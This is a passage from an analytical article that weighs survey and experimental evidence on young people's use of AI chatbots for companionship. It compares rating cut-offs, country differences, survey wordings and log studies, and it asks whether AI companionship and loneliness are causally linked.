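The researchers sorted users' ratings of their AI companionship into low, medium and high. In most countries, medium was the most common level. The coverage doesn't include the questions, the answer scale or the cut-offs between levels.

The researchers may have measured AI companionship in the same way as friendship, but none of the journalists says so, and Век describes the friendship ratings in two different ways. In one article, it describes the 41% for in-person friends as the share who reported a high level of support and closeness, which suggests that the researchers combined answers to several questions. In the other, it describes the 41% as the share who gave the highest rating, which sounds more like the top answer to a single question.

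The share of users who give high ratings can depend heavily on the cut-off. For example, a survey might ask users to rate three statements about support and closeness from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). A user who answers "agree" to all three scores 12 out of 15, which counts as high if the cut-off is 12 but medium if it is 13. If many users agree but few strongly agree, raising the cut-off by one point could reduce the share with high ratings from half of users to a tenth.

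Medium ratings were generally the most common, but Australia must be an exception or very close to one. There, 48% of users gave a high rating and 52% gave a medium or low one, so medium could be the largest group only if fewer than 4% gave a low rating. In Poland, 88% gave a medium or low rating, but the split between the two could be almost anything. Antipov overstates the Polish result by writing that only 12% of users gave a positive rating, since a medium rating may well be favourable.

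A high rating also doesn't show that someone relies on AI. Zofia, the invented student who chatted about films at a railway station, could rate those two hours highly and never repeat them. A lonely 16-year-old who talks to a Replika character every night is much more likely to rely on AI, but she might give it a medium rating because it forgets what she told it last week.

### Comparison with human friends

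Almost half of Australian users rated their AI companionship highly. High ratings were less common for in-person friends (41%) and online-only friends (26%), but the 41% covers all 16 countries, and the press accounts don't include a separate figure for Australia. Young Australians may be generous raters. If 60% of them rated their in-person friends highly, for example, AI would still come well behind.

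The researchers advised caution about any such comparison, writing in a passage Gault quotes that young people "may have different expectations" of AI companions and human friends. For example, someone may expect a friend to remember her birthday, keep her secrets and take her side in an argument, and give a medium rating to a friend who does two of these. If she expects only quick, kind replies from ChatGPT, she may rate it higher for providing them, even though the friend does more for her.

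The ratings for friends and AI also differ in which relationships they cover. Respondents rated friends they already considered close, which mostly excluded distant or disappointing friendships. The AI ratings may include anyone who had used it for company, even people who tried it once and were bored. This difference lowers the ratings for AI relative to those for friends, while modest expectations raise them. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

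It is safer to compare how many young people have a highly rated relationship of each kind. About 93% of respondents had a close in-person friend, and 41% of those rated the friendship highly, or about 38% of all respondents. About 37% had an online-only friend, and 26% of those rated the friendship highly, or about 10% of all respondents. In most countries, fewer users gave AI a high rating than a medium one, so less than half of users rated it highly. If a third of young people in such a country had used AI for company, fewer than 17% of all its young people could have rated it highly, which is less than half the share with a highly rated in-person friend. These approximate results don't remove the problem of different expectations, but they show that a highly rated AI companion is much less common than a highly rated friend.

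Ratings of in-person friendships are also linked to wellbeing. According to Век, respondents with a good in-person friendship had about twice the chance of being in the group with the highest wellbeing as those without one. The Russian word for "chance" can mean either probability or odds, the ratio of those in the group to those outside it. If 30% of people without such a friendship were in the top group, doubling the probability would put 60% of those with one there, but doubling the odds would put only about 46% there. Either difference would be substantial, but neither would show that the friendship caused the higher wellbeing. Век reports a much weaker link for online-only friends. The coverage includes no such result for AI companionship, so it is unclear whether Australians who rated it highly have better lives than those who rated it poorly.

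### Why might Australia and Poland differ so much?

About 330 users in each country rated AI companionship, so the margin of error is about 5 points for Australia, 3.5 for Poland, and 6 for the difference between them. With Australia at 48%, that difference is 36 points. Even if only 100 people in each country had rated it, the margin for the difference would be about 12 points.

Australia and Poland may well be the highest and lowest of the 16 countries, since journalists tend to choose striking examples. The highest and lowest results always differ somewhat by chance. If the true share of users giving a high rating were 30% in every country, and each country had 330 users, the gap between the highest and lowest results would typically be about 9 points. The actual gap is four times as large, so it is almost certainly not due to chance alone. Smaller gaps are less reliable, since two countries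 5 points apart could easily swap places in another round of interviews.

Differences in who uses AI for company could explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. Suppose that in both countries, 12 of every 100 young people value a chatbot's company highly. If only 25 of every 100 young Australians have used AI this way, 48% of those users would rate it highly. If 45 of every 100 young Poles have done so, many out of curiosity, the figure for Poland would be about 27%. For that figure to fall to 12%, every young person in Poland would have to have used AI for company.

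Young Poles don't seem to limit chatbots to practical tasks, either. *Nowy powiernik pokolenia Z?* (Chum, 2026), an article on a Polish telecoms site, describes a separate national study by two foundations, Fundacja PZU and Fundacja Dbam o Mój Zasięg. In that study, one in five Gen Z users of AI talked to it about their emotions and problems, and some said they confided in AI more often than in another person. The question differed from Gallup's and didn't measure quality. But the finding makes it less likely that Polish ratings are low simply because young Poles never have personal conversations with AI.

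Different answering habits are another possible explanation. People in some countries readily choose the ends of a scale, while people elsewhere prefer the middle, even when their experiences are alike. Suppose scores run from 1 to 5, high ratings start at 4, and each country's scores form a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.8. The average scores would have to be about 4.0 in Australia and 3.1 in Poland for 48% of Australians and 12% of Poles to reach 4. If more cautious answering lowered Polish scores by half a point, about 29% of Poles would reach 4 without that effect, and the gap would shrink from 36 points to 19.

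Translation could also widen the gap. English speakers use "friend" for anyone from a classmate to a confidant, whereas Poles usually keep *przyjaciel* for someone very close and call others *kolega* or *znajomy*. Poles would find it harder to agree that an AI is "like a friend" if the translator chose *przyjaciel*. "Companion" is also hard to translate, because its closest equivalent, *towarzysz*, was how Communist Party members addressed one another. A good translator would probably avoid it, but the alternatives have slightly different meanings.

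Panel recruitment seems a weaker explanation. If the true share of enthusiasts among Australia's AI companionship users were 12%, a panel would show 48% only if enthusiasts were nearly seven times as likely to join as other users. A difference that large is hard to believe, especially since everyone in this comparison has already used AI for company. And if Australia and Poland both used online panels, the same bias would probably raise both figures.

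The researchers could use data they already have to test how much answering habits matter, by comparing each country's ratings of AI with its ratings of in-person friends. If 60% of Australians and 20% of Poles rated their in-person friends highly, much of the gap in AI ratings would probably come from how people in the two countries use the scale, or from the translation. If both figures were near 41%, those explanations would be much weaker, and young Australians would probably be getting something from AI companionship that young Poles are not.

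## Do other surveys also find about a third?

Several other surveys have produced figures near a third, but they measured different behaviour in different groups. Results from questions about AI companionship range from 3% to 72%. Much of that range is due to the wording of the questions, and much of the rest is due to respondents' age, their country and how pollsters recruited them.

### The surveys and their questions

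The Digital Wellness Lab's own survey, published in May 2026, has the closest wording. It ran from 13 November to 31 December 2025 and covered roughly 1,000 teenagers in each of the United States, Brazil and France, all of whom belonged to online panels and had used a chatbot before. The lab asked how often they used chatbots for various activities, including "Socialize (e.g., interact for companionship)". The share answering "often" or "almost always" was 31% in the United States, 34% in Brazil and 14% in France. Google, which makes Gemini, sponsored the survey, and the lab told participants that its lead researcher had done paid consulting for the company. The lab says its own investigators designed and analysed the study independently.

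Rainie and Husser's poll, run at Elon University in North Carolina, covers adults of all ages. In May 2026, the polling firm YouGov screened just over 4,000 American internet users from online panels. Rainie and Husser counted people as companion users if they had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes: entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, role-play and romantic chat. By that standard, 27% were companion users. Of these, 66% ticked entertainment and only 20% companionship when lonely.

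Two surveys by Pew, an American research organisation, used probability samples. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, whom the polling company Ipsos reached through their parents between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Of all these teenagers, 16% had ever used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12% had used one for emotional support or advice. *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026) covers 5,119 American adults questioned in February 2026. About one in five of those under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

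Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for young people, ran an earlier survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. Of these, 719 came from a probability panel and 341 from a nonprobability panel, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025). Nearly three in four had used AI companions, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), and CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, a post by California's school boards association, gives the figure as 72%. The researchers described AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", according to Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025).

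The table lists the questions roughly from least to most demanding. Rainie and Husser asked only companion users their follow-up questions, so the table converts those answers into shares of all adult internet users, with the original percentages in brackets.

| What respondents reported | Survey | Respondents and fieldwork | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI companion | Common Sense Media | US, 13–17, Apr–May 2025 | Two-thirds probability | 72% |
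| Used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including entertainment | Rainie and Husser | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Online panels | 27% |
| Ever used a chatbot for casual conversation | McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17, Sep–Oct 2025 | Probability | 16% |
| Used AI for companionship | Gallup | 16 countries, 15–22, May–Aug 2026 | Mostly online panels | 33% |
| Used AI companions for social or relational purposes | EMARKETER | US, 13–17, Apr–May 2025 | Two-thirds probability | about 33% |
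| Ever used a chatbot for emotional support or advice | McClain and colleagues | US, 13–17, Sep–Oct 2025 | Probability | 12% |
| Get emotional support from chatbots | Pew Research Center | US, 18–29, Feb 2026 | Probability | about 20% |
| Used AI in the past six months for companionship when lonely | Rainie and Husser | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Online panels | about 5% (20% of companion users) |
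| Socialise with chatbots often or almost always | Digital Wellness Lab | Chatbot users, 13–17, Nov–Dec 2025 | Online panels | US 31%, Brazil 34%, France 14% |
| Consider AI a friend | Rainie and Husser | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Online panels | about 8% (31% of companion users) |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | Rainie and Husser | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Online panels | about 3% (11% of companion users) |

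### How much depends on wording

Rainie and Husser's results are the best guide to the effect of wording, because the same people answered all the questions in the same week. Under the broad definition, 27% of adult internet users were companion users, but only about 5% had used AI for companionship when lonely, and about 3% would rather talk with AI than with friends or family. The ninefold difference between 27% and 3% therefore comes from what the questions asked.

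Including entertainment may have raised the 27% considerably. The most common of the other six purposes was personal advice, which 38% of companion users ticked. Without entertainment, companion users would therefore make up between 10% (0.38 × 0.27) and 27% of adult internet users.

Even questions that sound alike produced different answers. In Rainie and Husser's poll, 20% of companion users ticked companionship when lonely for the past six months, while 38% agreed that they sometimes chatted with AI "just to feel less alone". The second figure is probably higher both because people were asked to agree rather than tick an option and because the question had no six-month limit. Asked whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes, but only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when the other options were "just a tool" and mostly a tool with some friendly conversations. The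 middle option, which 38% chose, probably attracted some who would otherwise have called AI a friend.

The gap is wider still in the Common Sense Media survey, where 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion but only about a third had done so for social or relational purposes. More than half of the users presumably had other reasons, such as amusement or curiosity. The 72% is also hard to reconcile with McClain and colleagues' finding, a few months later, that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots of any kind. AI companions are chatbots, so the first share shouldn't be larger, and chance alone wouldn't normally produce an 8-point difference. Some teenagers may have counted video game characters or voice assistants as digital friends.

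Gallup asked about companionship itself, which is narrower than Rainie and Husser's broad definition but wider than their item about loneliness. Among the same young people, the figure would probably have been well above 33% if Gallup had counted entertainment, and well below 33% if it had counted only company when lonely.

### Four different thirds

Four of these results are close to a third. Gallup's 33% is the share of young people who had used AI for companionship, possibly only once. Common Sense Media's third is the share of American teenagers who had used AI companions for social or relational purposes. The Digital Wellness Lab's 31% is the share of American teenage chatbot users who often socialise with them. Rainie and Husser's 31%, which they round to "a third" in their summary, is the share of companion users who consider AI a friend.

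Two of the four have a narrower base than the whole population. If 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, as McClain and colleagues found, the lab's figure can be converted into a share of all American teenagers. Rainie and Husser's can be converted in the same way into a share of adult internet users:

lab, American teenagers: 0.31 × 0.64 ≈ 20%

Rainie and Husser, adult internet users: 0.31 × 0.27 ≈ 8%

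The lab's 31% is thus equivalent to a fifth of all American teenagers, and Rainie and Husser's figure to one in twelve adult internet users. The lab's 31% also excludes teenagers who socialise with chatbots only "sometimes" or "rarely", whom Gallup would probably have counted. This stricter threshold lowers the lab's figure, while its narrower base raises it, so the close match with Gallup's 33% is largely a coincidence.

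### Age, country and recruitment

In Rainie and Husser's poll, 36% of adults under 30 and 38% of those aged 30 to 49 were companion users, compared with 17% of those aged 50 to 64 and 14% of those 65 and over. The overall figure of 27% is therefore a poor comparison for Gallup's respondents. The 36% for adults under 30 is a better match in age, although it includes people who used AI only for entertainment. People in their thirties and forties were about as likely to be companion users as adults under 30, so the poll gives no reason to think AI companionship is specific to Gen Z.

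Country is the more likely explanation for the gap between France and the other two countries in the lab's survey. The lab asked the same question in all three at the same time and recruited through the same survey company, yet French teenagers were less than half as likely as Americans to socialise often with chatbots. They were also less likely to agree that chatbots can serve as a friend (21%, compared with 38% in the United States and 48% in Brazil). Less frequent use can't fully explain this, because even among daily users, 26% in France said they had real emotional conversations with their chatbot, compared with 51% in the United States. The lab required parental consent in France but not in the United States, which may have kept some teenagers out, but it also required consent in Brazil, where the figures were highest. Translation may also have contributed to the gap.

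The two surveys of American teenagers disagree, and neither age nor country can explain why. McClain and colleagues found that 16% had ever had a casual conversation with a chatbot, which is 25% of teenage chatbot users (16 ÷ 64). A few weeks later, 31% of the lab's American respondents said they socialised with chatbots often or almost always, a higher share even though the lab asked about more frequent use.

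Recruitment is the most plausible reason. Ipsos builds its panel by drawing home addresses at random, whereas the lab's respondents had joined panels in other ways. These figures don't show heavier AI use among the lab's respondents, though one would expect it of people on such panels. About 36% of the lab's American respondents used a chatbot daily, compared with nearly half of the chatbot users in McClain and colleagues' sample. The lab's respondents may have been lonelier than other teenagers, or more inclined to agree with whatever a questionnaire suggested. The teenagers in the Pew survey, whom Ipsos had reached through their parents, may also have kept some things to themselves. Careless answers can't explain much of the difference, even if the lab's attention checks missed some. If a tenth of the lab's respondents had answered at random, they would have contributed at most 4 points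 to the 31%, since two of the five answers counted as frequent use.

Gallup used nonprobability samples in 14 of its 16 countries. The two Pew surveys suggest that a probability sample might have produced a figure noticeably lower than 33%, at least in the United States. We can only guess how much lower, because neither Pew question mentions companionship and the teenagers in the first survey were younger than most of Gallup's respondents.

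### Why the figures don't form a trend

In order of fieldwork, the main results are 72% in spring 2025, 16% that autumn, 31% among American chatbot users that winter, 27% in May 2026 and 33% in summer 2026. These figures don't form a believable trend, because AI companionship would have had to collapse within months and then nearly double by Christmas. Common Sense Media found about a third in 2025 and Gallup found about a third in 2026, but this is also weak evidence that nothing changed in a year. Common Sense Media's figure covers Americans aged 13 to 17, while Gallup's covers people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, who answered a different question.

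To measure change, researchers have to repeat the same question with the same kind of sample. Common Sense Media (2026) studied AI use among children aged 9 to 17, but that study doesn't continue the 2025 survey. The organisation calls it its first census of AI use by young people and intends it as a baseline for future tracking.

### Shares of people and shares of messages

Surveys count people, while studies of usage logs mostly count messages. One analysis of ChatGPT conversations found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. Games and role-play made up another 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A small share of messages can come from a large share of people, so these figures don't establish the article's claim that most users see ChatGPT as a tool and not a friend. They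 also don't show how unevenly those people use AI for company.

Suppose 100 young people each send 300 messages a month, and 2% of the 30,000 messages seek company. If 33 people sent those 600 messages, they could have sent about 18 each, enough for a few short conversations. Or 30 of them could have sent four each, while the other three sent 160 each, more than half of everything they typed. Both cases give the same overall shares, 33% of people and 2% of messages, but people come close to relying on a chatbot only in the second.

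A study of chat logs found a similar contrast. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 volunteers, about 825,000 prompt-and-reply exchanges. They used a language model to label ChatGPT's role in each exchange as advisor, assistant or companion. By mid-2025, nearly 70% of participants had at least one companion exchange in a given month, but such exchanges averaged only 9.1% of each person's total. In May 2024, the figures were about 40% and 5.7%.

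The 9.1% is well above 2% partly because the volunteers were heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each. The two studies also counted different things. The larger analysis sorted messages by topic, whereas Karnam and colleagues looked at the relationship between user and chatbot, so a friendly chat about football could count as companionship only in their study.

The 70% is less reliable than the 9.1%. The model's labels for these roles were accurate 72% of the time in a test against human judgement, and one mislabelled exchange is enough to make someone a companion user for the month. Participants averaged about 117 exchanges a month. If the model wrongly labelled just 1% of ordinary exchanges as companionship, the chance that a person with 117 of them would have at least one such error is:

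1 − 0.99^117 ≈ 69%

Errors on that scale could produce most of the 70% by themselves, but they would add only about one point to the 9.1%.

ChatGPT logs also leave out companion apps, but this gap seems fairly small, at least for American adults. Among the companion users Rainie and Husser surveyed, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. Only 1% named Character.AI as the chatbot they used most. Teenagers may use companion apps more.

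Logs can also reveal behaviour that people wouldn't think to report. *RealCompanion* (2026) covers 430 days of conversations between ten people and an AI companion, counting each person's days separately. The AI sent the first message on 217 of those days. A survey question about "using" AI for company implies that the person starts the conversation. Ten people can't represent users in general, but the result suggests that pollsters could usefully ask who starts it.

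The most direct check on the 33% would be to ask people Gallup's question and then read their logs. Karnam and colleagues came fairly close. They asked their 300 volunteers what they mainly used ChatGPT for, and 46% mentioned entertainment and casual conversation. That is well below the nearly 70% whose logs contained a companion exchange in a typical month by mid-2025. Some volunteers may have forgotten such exchanges or been reluctant to mention them, but labelling errors could also explain the difference.

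## Are people who use AI for companionship lonelier, and why?

Young people who had used AI for companionship reported more loneliness than those who hadn't. Gault and Antipov both report this, but neither gives the size of the gap. Gault quotes the researchers as saying their data can't show whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

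The two journalists don't name the loneliness scale either. Gault writes of "higher levels of loneliness", which sounds like an average score, while Antipov writes that users more often reported feeling socially isolated, which sounds like a share of people. If the friendship survey reused the item on lacking companionship from the Digital Wellness Lab's 2025 questionnaire, the wording alone could create some of the gap, because someone who has just said she lacks companionship may be more likely to call her chats with ChatGPT companionship.

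The researchers adjusted for age, gender, country and other factors when they linked short videos to lower life ratings, according to Век. The press accounts don't mention a similar adjustment for AI companionship and loneliness. Without one, some of the gap could reflect other differences between users and non-users. For example, if 19-year-olds were both lonelier and more likely to use AI for companionship than 15-year-olds, users would be lonelier on average even if AI had no effect on loneliness.

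### Three explanations

Loneliness may lead people to chatbots. A 16-year-old whose friends have stopped inviting her out might start talking to a Replika character in the evenings. If loneliness usually comes first, researchers who follow the same people for a year should see it rise before AI use does. An experiment that gave people a chatbot, or took one away, wouldn't necessarily change how lonely they were.

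The survey offers some indirect support for this. Gault reports that six in ten respondents often or always scrolled through online content when they felt lonely, but the coverage doesn't include a similar figure for using a chatbot.

AI use may instead make people lonelier, most plausibly by replacing time with others. The same 16-year-old might have had plenty of invitations but turned them down because evenings with Replika were easier. If this explanation is right, AI use would rise before loneliness did. In an experiment, people who started using a chatbot would become lonelier than a comparison group, and people who gave one up would become less lonely.

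Or something else may cause both the loneliness and the AI use. A student who moves to a new city sees her old friends less and has more empty evenings. She becomes lonelier and talks to ChatGPT more, but neither change causes the other. In that case, the loneliness gap should shrink when researchers compare people in similar circumstances, and giving people a chatbot or taking it away should have little effect on how lonely they are.

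These explanations can all be true at once, even of the same person. AI users could also be lonelier than non-users even if chatbots relieve loneliness, just as people who took a painkiller this morning are probably in more pain than people who didn't, even though painkillers work. Suppose lonely young people average 50 on a loneliness scale and everyone else averages 40. If the lonely group uses AI for company and no one else does, and it lowers the group's average to 45, users will still be 5 points lonelier than everyone else in a survey.

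### Device attachment and trusted adults

Strong attachment to devices is one possible third factor. According to FingerLakes1.com, the researchers measured it with three items: time spent on the respondent's most-used platform, online activity in bed at night, and how often the respondent felt lost without a phone. Век reports that 42% of very attached respondents were markedly lonely, compared with 20% of those with low attachment. The shares with symptoms of moderate or severe anxiety or depression were 51% and 23%, respectively. These symptom figures come from a screening questionnaire, not from diagnoses.

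A 22-point difference in loneliness is large, but it would explain much of the AI gap only if users were far more attached to their devices than other young people. Suppose, to keep things simple, that everyone is either highly attached or not, with loneliness rates of 42% and 20%. If 40% of AI companionship users and 25% of everyone else were highly attached, the resulting gap would be:

(0.40 − 0.25) × 22 ≈ 3 points

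Attachment alone would produce a 10-point gap only if the share of highly attached people differed by about 45 points between the two groups.

Device attachment is also difficult to adjust for because AI companionship can raise it. For someone who spends most of her online time on Character.AI, hours with the chatbot may count as time on her most-used platform, and late-night conversations count as online activity in bed. If AI companionship made her lonelier by keeping her up at night, adjusting for attachment would remove part of the effect under study. Loneliness may also make people feel lost without a phone, since many lonely people reach others only through their phones.

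The lack of a trusted adult outside the family is a clearer candidate, because chatting to an AI is unlikely to drive such an adult away. In the survey, this characteristic stood out most among respondents with no close friends of any kind, even after the adjustments described earlier. A teenager with nobody to confide in might well feel lonely and also take her problems to a chatbot. But the coverage doesn't report whether young people without a trusted adult used AI for company more often.

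Friendlessness can't account for much of the gap, because so few respondents had no close friends. 93% had an in-person friend and another 4% had only digital ones, which leaves about 3% with neither. Suppose 60% of that 3% were lonely, compared with 25% of all other young people, and half of the 3% used AI for company. Loneliness would then be about 27% among users and 26% among everyone else. Lacking a trusted adult could explain much of the gap only if it also mattered for young people who have friends. That is possible, since respondents with a trusted adult outside the family rated their lives higher.

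Friendship quality may be a more promising explanation. Gault reports that respondents with strong in-person friendships felt lonely less often, while the quality of online-only friendships made no comparable difference. Most respondents with a close in-person friend didn't rate the friendship highly. Many young people who have friends may therefore still feel lonely, and may turn to a chatbot for something those friends don't provide. The researchers could check this by comparing users and non-users whose friendships are equally good.

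### Following people over time

Repeated surveys can show whether loneliness or AI use came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months to see whether changes in social chatbot use predicted later changes in loneliness, and the reverse.

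When asked a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots tended to become lonelier. But on a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, while chatbot use didn't significantly predict later changes in connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn treats loneliness leading to AI use as intuitive and AI use leading to loneliness as the more surprising result.

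The evidence that loneliness comes first seems the stronger of the two, because it rests on the better measure. Answers to a single question vary more for trivial reasons, such as a bad week. But a broad, stable measure may be slow to show a real change, so finding no effect on connection doesn't rule out some harm.

Even if people use chatbots more before they become lonelier, the chatbot use may not be the cause. For example, a participant who separated from her partner in March might talk to a chatbot more in April and feel lonelier by August, once friends had stopped checking on her. The separation could have caused both. The study was also exploratory, which makes chance findings more likely than in a test of one prediction fixed in advance.

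All four countries in the study were also in the Gallup survey, which makes its results easier to apply to the survey. But the study covered adults, whose friendships change more slowly than those of 15-year-olds, and it didn't include countries such as Brazil and Japan, where more young people use AI daily.

Some users may be at greater risk than others. A Stanford study of Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found lower wellbeing among those with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions, according to an article from Stanford's AI institute, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, which seems to describe an earlier version of the study, gives a correlation of −0.47 between wellbeing and using chatbots mainly for companionship. That is a fairly strong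 link, but it concerns wellbeing in general, not loneliness alone.

The Stanford result fits all three explanations, since people with few friends probably had lower wellbeing before they started using the app. It also applies only loosely to Gallup's respondents, because nearly all of them had a close friend and many probably used a general-purpose chatbot, as most American adults who use AI for company do. It is most relevant to the small minority of young people who have few friends and confide in a companion app.

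### What happens when people start using a chatbot

Experiments deal with third factors by assigning people to groups at random. The groups then differ only by chance in their friendships, family lives and attachment to devices, so a later difference in loneliness probably comes from what the researchers changed.

The trial with participants closest in age to Gallup's respondents was run at the University of British Columbia. Nearly 300 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a fellow student, chatting with an AI companion or writing a line in a journal. Only the students who texted a peer became measurably less lonely. Antipov reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in that group and about 2% among those who talked to the chatbot.

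This is evidence against the idea that chatbots quickly make young people lonelier, since two weeks of talking to one did no visible harm. It is also evidence against chatbots as a good remedy for loneliness. A peer can become a friend, invite you to lunch and introduce you to other people, and first-semester students are unusually open to all of that.

The trial was too small to detect modest effects, however. With about 100 students in each group, and a correlation of 0.7 between each student's loneliness before and after, the margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly:

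1.96 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) × √(2 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.21

An AI companion could have raised or lowered loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation without the researchers detecting it. The students also used a chatbot because the researchers asked them to. Someone who chooses to use one may get more from it, or may be more likely to let it replace other company.

In other research, by De Freitas and colleagues, AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. This seems to contradict the British Columbia result, but the two may be compatible if the relief is short-lived. Metko makes a similar distinction in a newsletter post about research on chatbots and loneliness, writing that AI can lift mood immediately but human relationships more reliably produce a lasting reduction in loneliness.

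The Gallup survey found a similar split for scrolling. Respondents who scrolled when they were lonely found it almost as helpful as others found seeing friends, according to Gault, but frequent scrollers tended to rate their lives lower. An activity can feel helpful in the moment without making someone less lonely a month later.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people or emotional dependence on AI.

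If a third of the participants had personal conversations and a third had non-personal ones, each group had about 327 people. Under the same assumptions as before, the margin of error for the difference in loneliness between them is about 0.12 standard deviations. Talking to a chatbot about personal matters therefore didn't make people much lonelier than talking to it about other things. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether they would have been less lonely without one.

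### What happens when people stop

Zhao and colleagues instead paid people to give up AI. Between May and July 2026, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to avoid AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' accounts for messages sent from other devices. The one-day group was the comparison group, and its members also knew the study was about giving up AI.

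Loneliness fell more among people who gave up AI for two weeks than in the comparison group, by 0.10 standard deviations (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). This effect is small. If loneliness scores form a bell curve, a drop of that size would lower the share of people who count as lonely from a third to about 30%. By the same method, the gap in the Gallup survey between very attached respondents (42% lonely) and less attached respondents (20%) is about 0.64 standard deviations, more than six times as large.

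The 95% range calculated from the p-value is about −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be nearly twice the estimate or close to zero. The researchers had planned a sample big enough to detect an effect of 0.3, three times the one they found. Studies that detect effects much smaller than they were designed for tend to overestimate them.

Participants on the longer break reported meeting more people in person and feeling more supported, which fits the result. When Zhao and colleagues asked how their social interactions had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. A question like that can easily turn into a longer conversation. But the break had no significant effect on participants' mood or broader wellbeing.

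The effect of taking a break from AI did not depend on how much time people spent on it each day. This fits less well with the explanation that AI makes people lonelier by replacing conversations, because the heaviest daily users should then gain most from a break. The effect was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. They may have got out of the habit of asking others for help, but early adopters may also differ from later ones in many ways.

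Unequal dropout may also have biased the results. About 26% of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, probably because people on the longer break could earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. If less lonely people in the one-day group were more likely to drop out, that group would look lonelier than it was, which would exaggerate the effect of the two-week break. Zhao and colleagues ran a separate analysis that accounted for dropout and got similar results.

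Participants also knew whether they were on the long break, and someone who has just gone two weeks without AI may expect to feel more sociable and answer accordingly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, if anything larger than before. By then participants could use AI again, and among those who shared usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they used ChatGPT. The remaining difference in loneliness could be due to lasting changes in social habits or to participants' expectations.

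The main limitation for AI companionship is that 84% of these people used ChatGPT most often for productivity. A fifth had never used it socially, and only 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who rely on a chatbot for company. Giving it up might reduce those people's loneliness more, if they went back to their friends, or increase it, if they had nobody else.

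The result may be more relevant to the 82% of Gallup's respondents who used AI to look things up than to the 33% who used it for companionship. A 17-year-old who asks ChatGPT about her chemistry homework might otherwise have messaged a classmate. But teenagers see classmates all day at school, so they may lose less human contact by asking AI than adults who work from home.

Practical use still can't explain much of the loneliness gap in the survey, even if it affects young people just as it seems to affect these adults. If 30% of respondents use AI daily, then by the earlier estimates daily users would be 45% of those who had used AI for companionship and 22% of those who hadn't. If practical use makes daily users 0.10 standard deviations lonelier than everyone else, that 23-point difference would make the companionship group only about 0.02 standard deviations lonelier, far too little for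 a survey of this size to detect.
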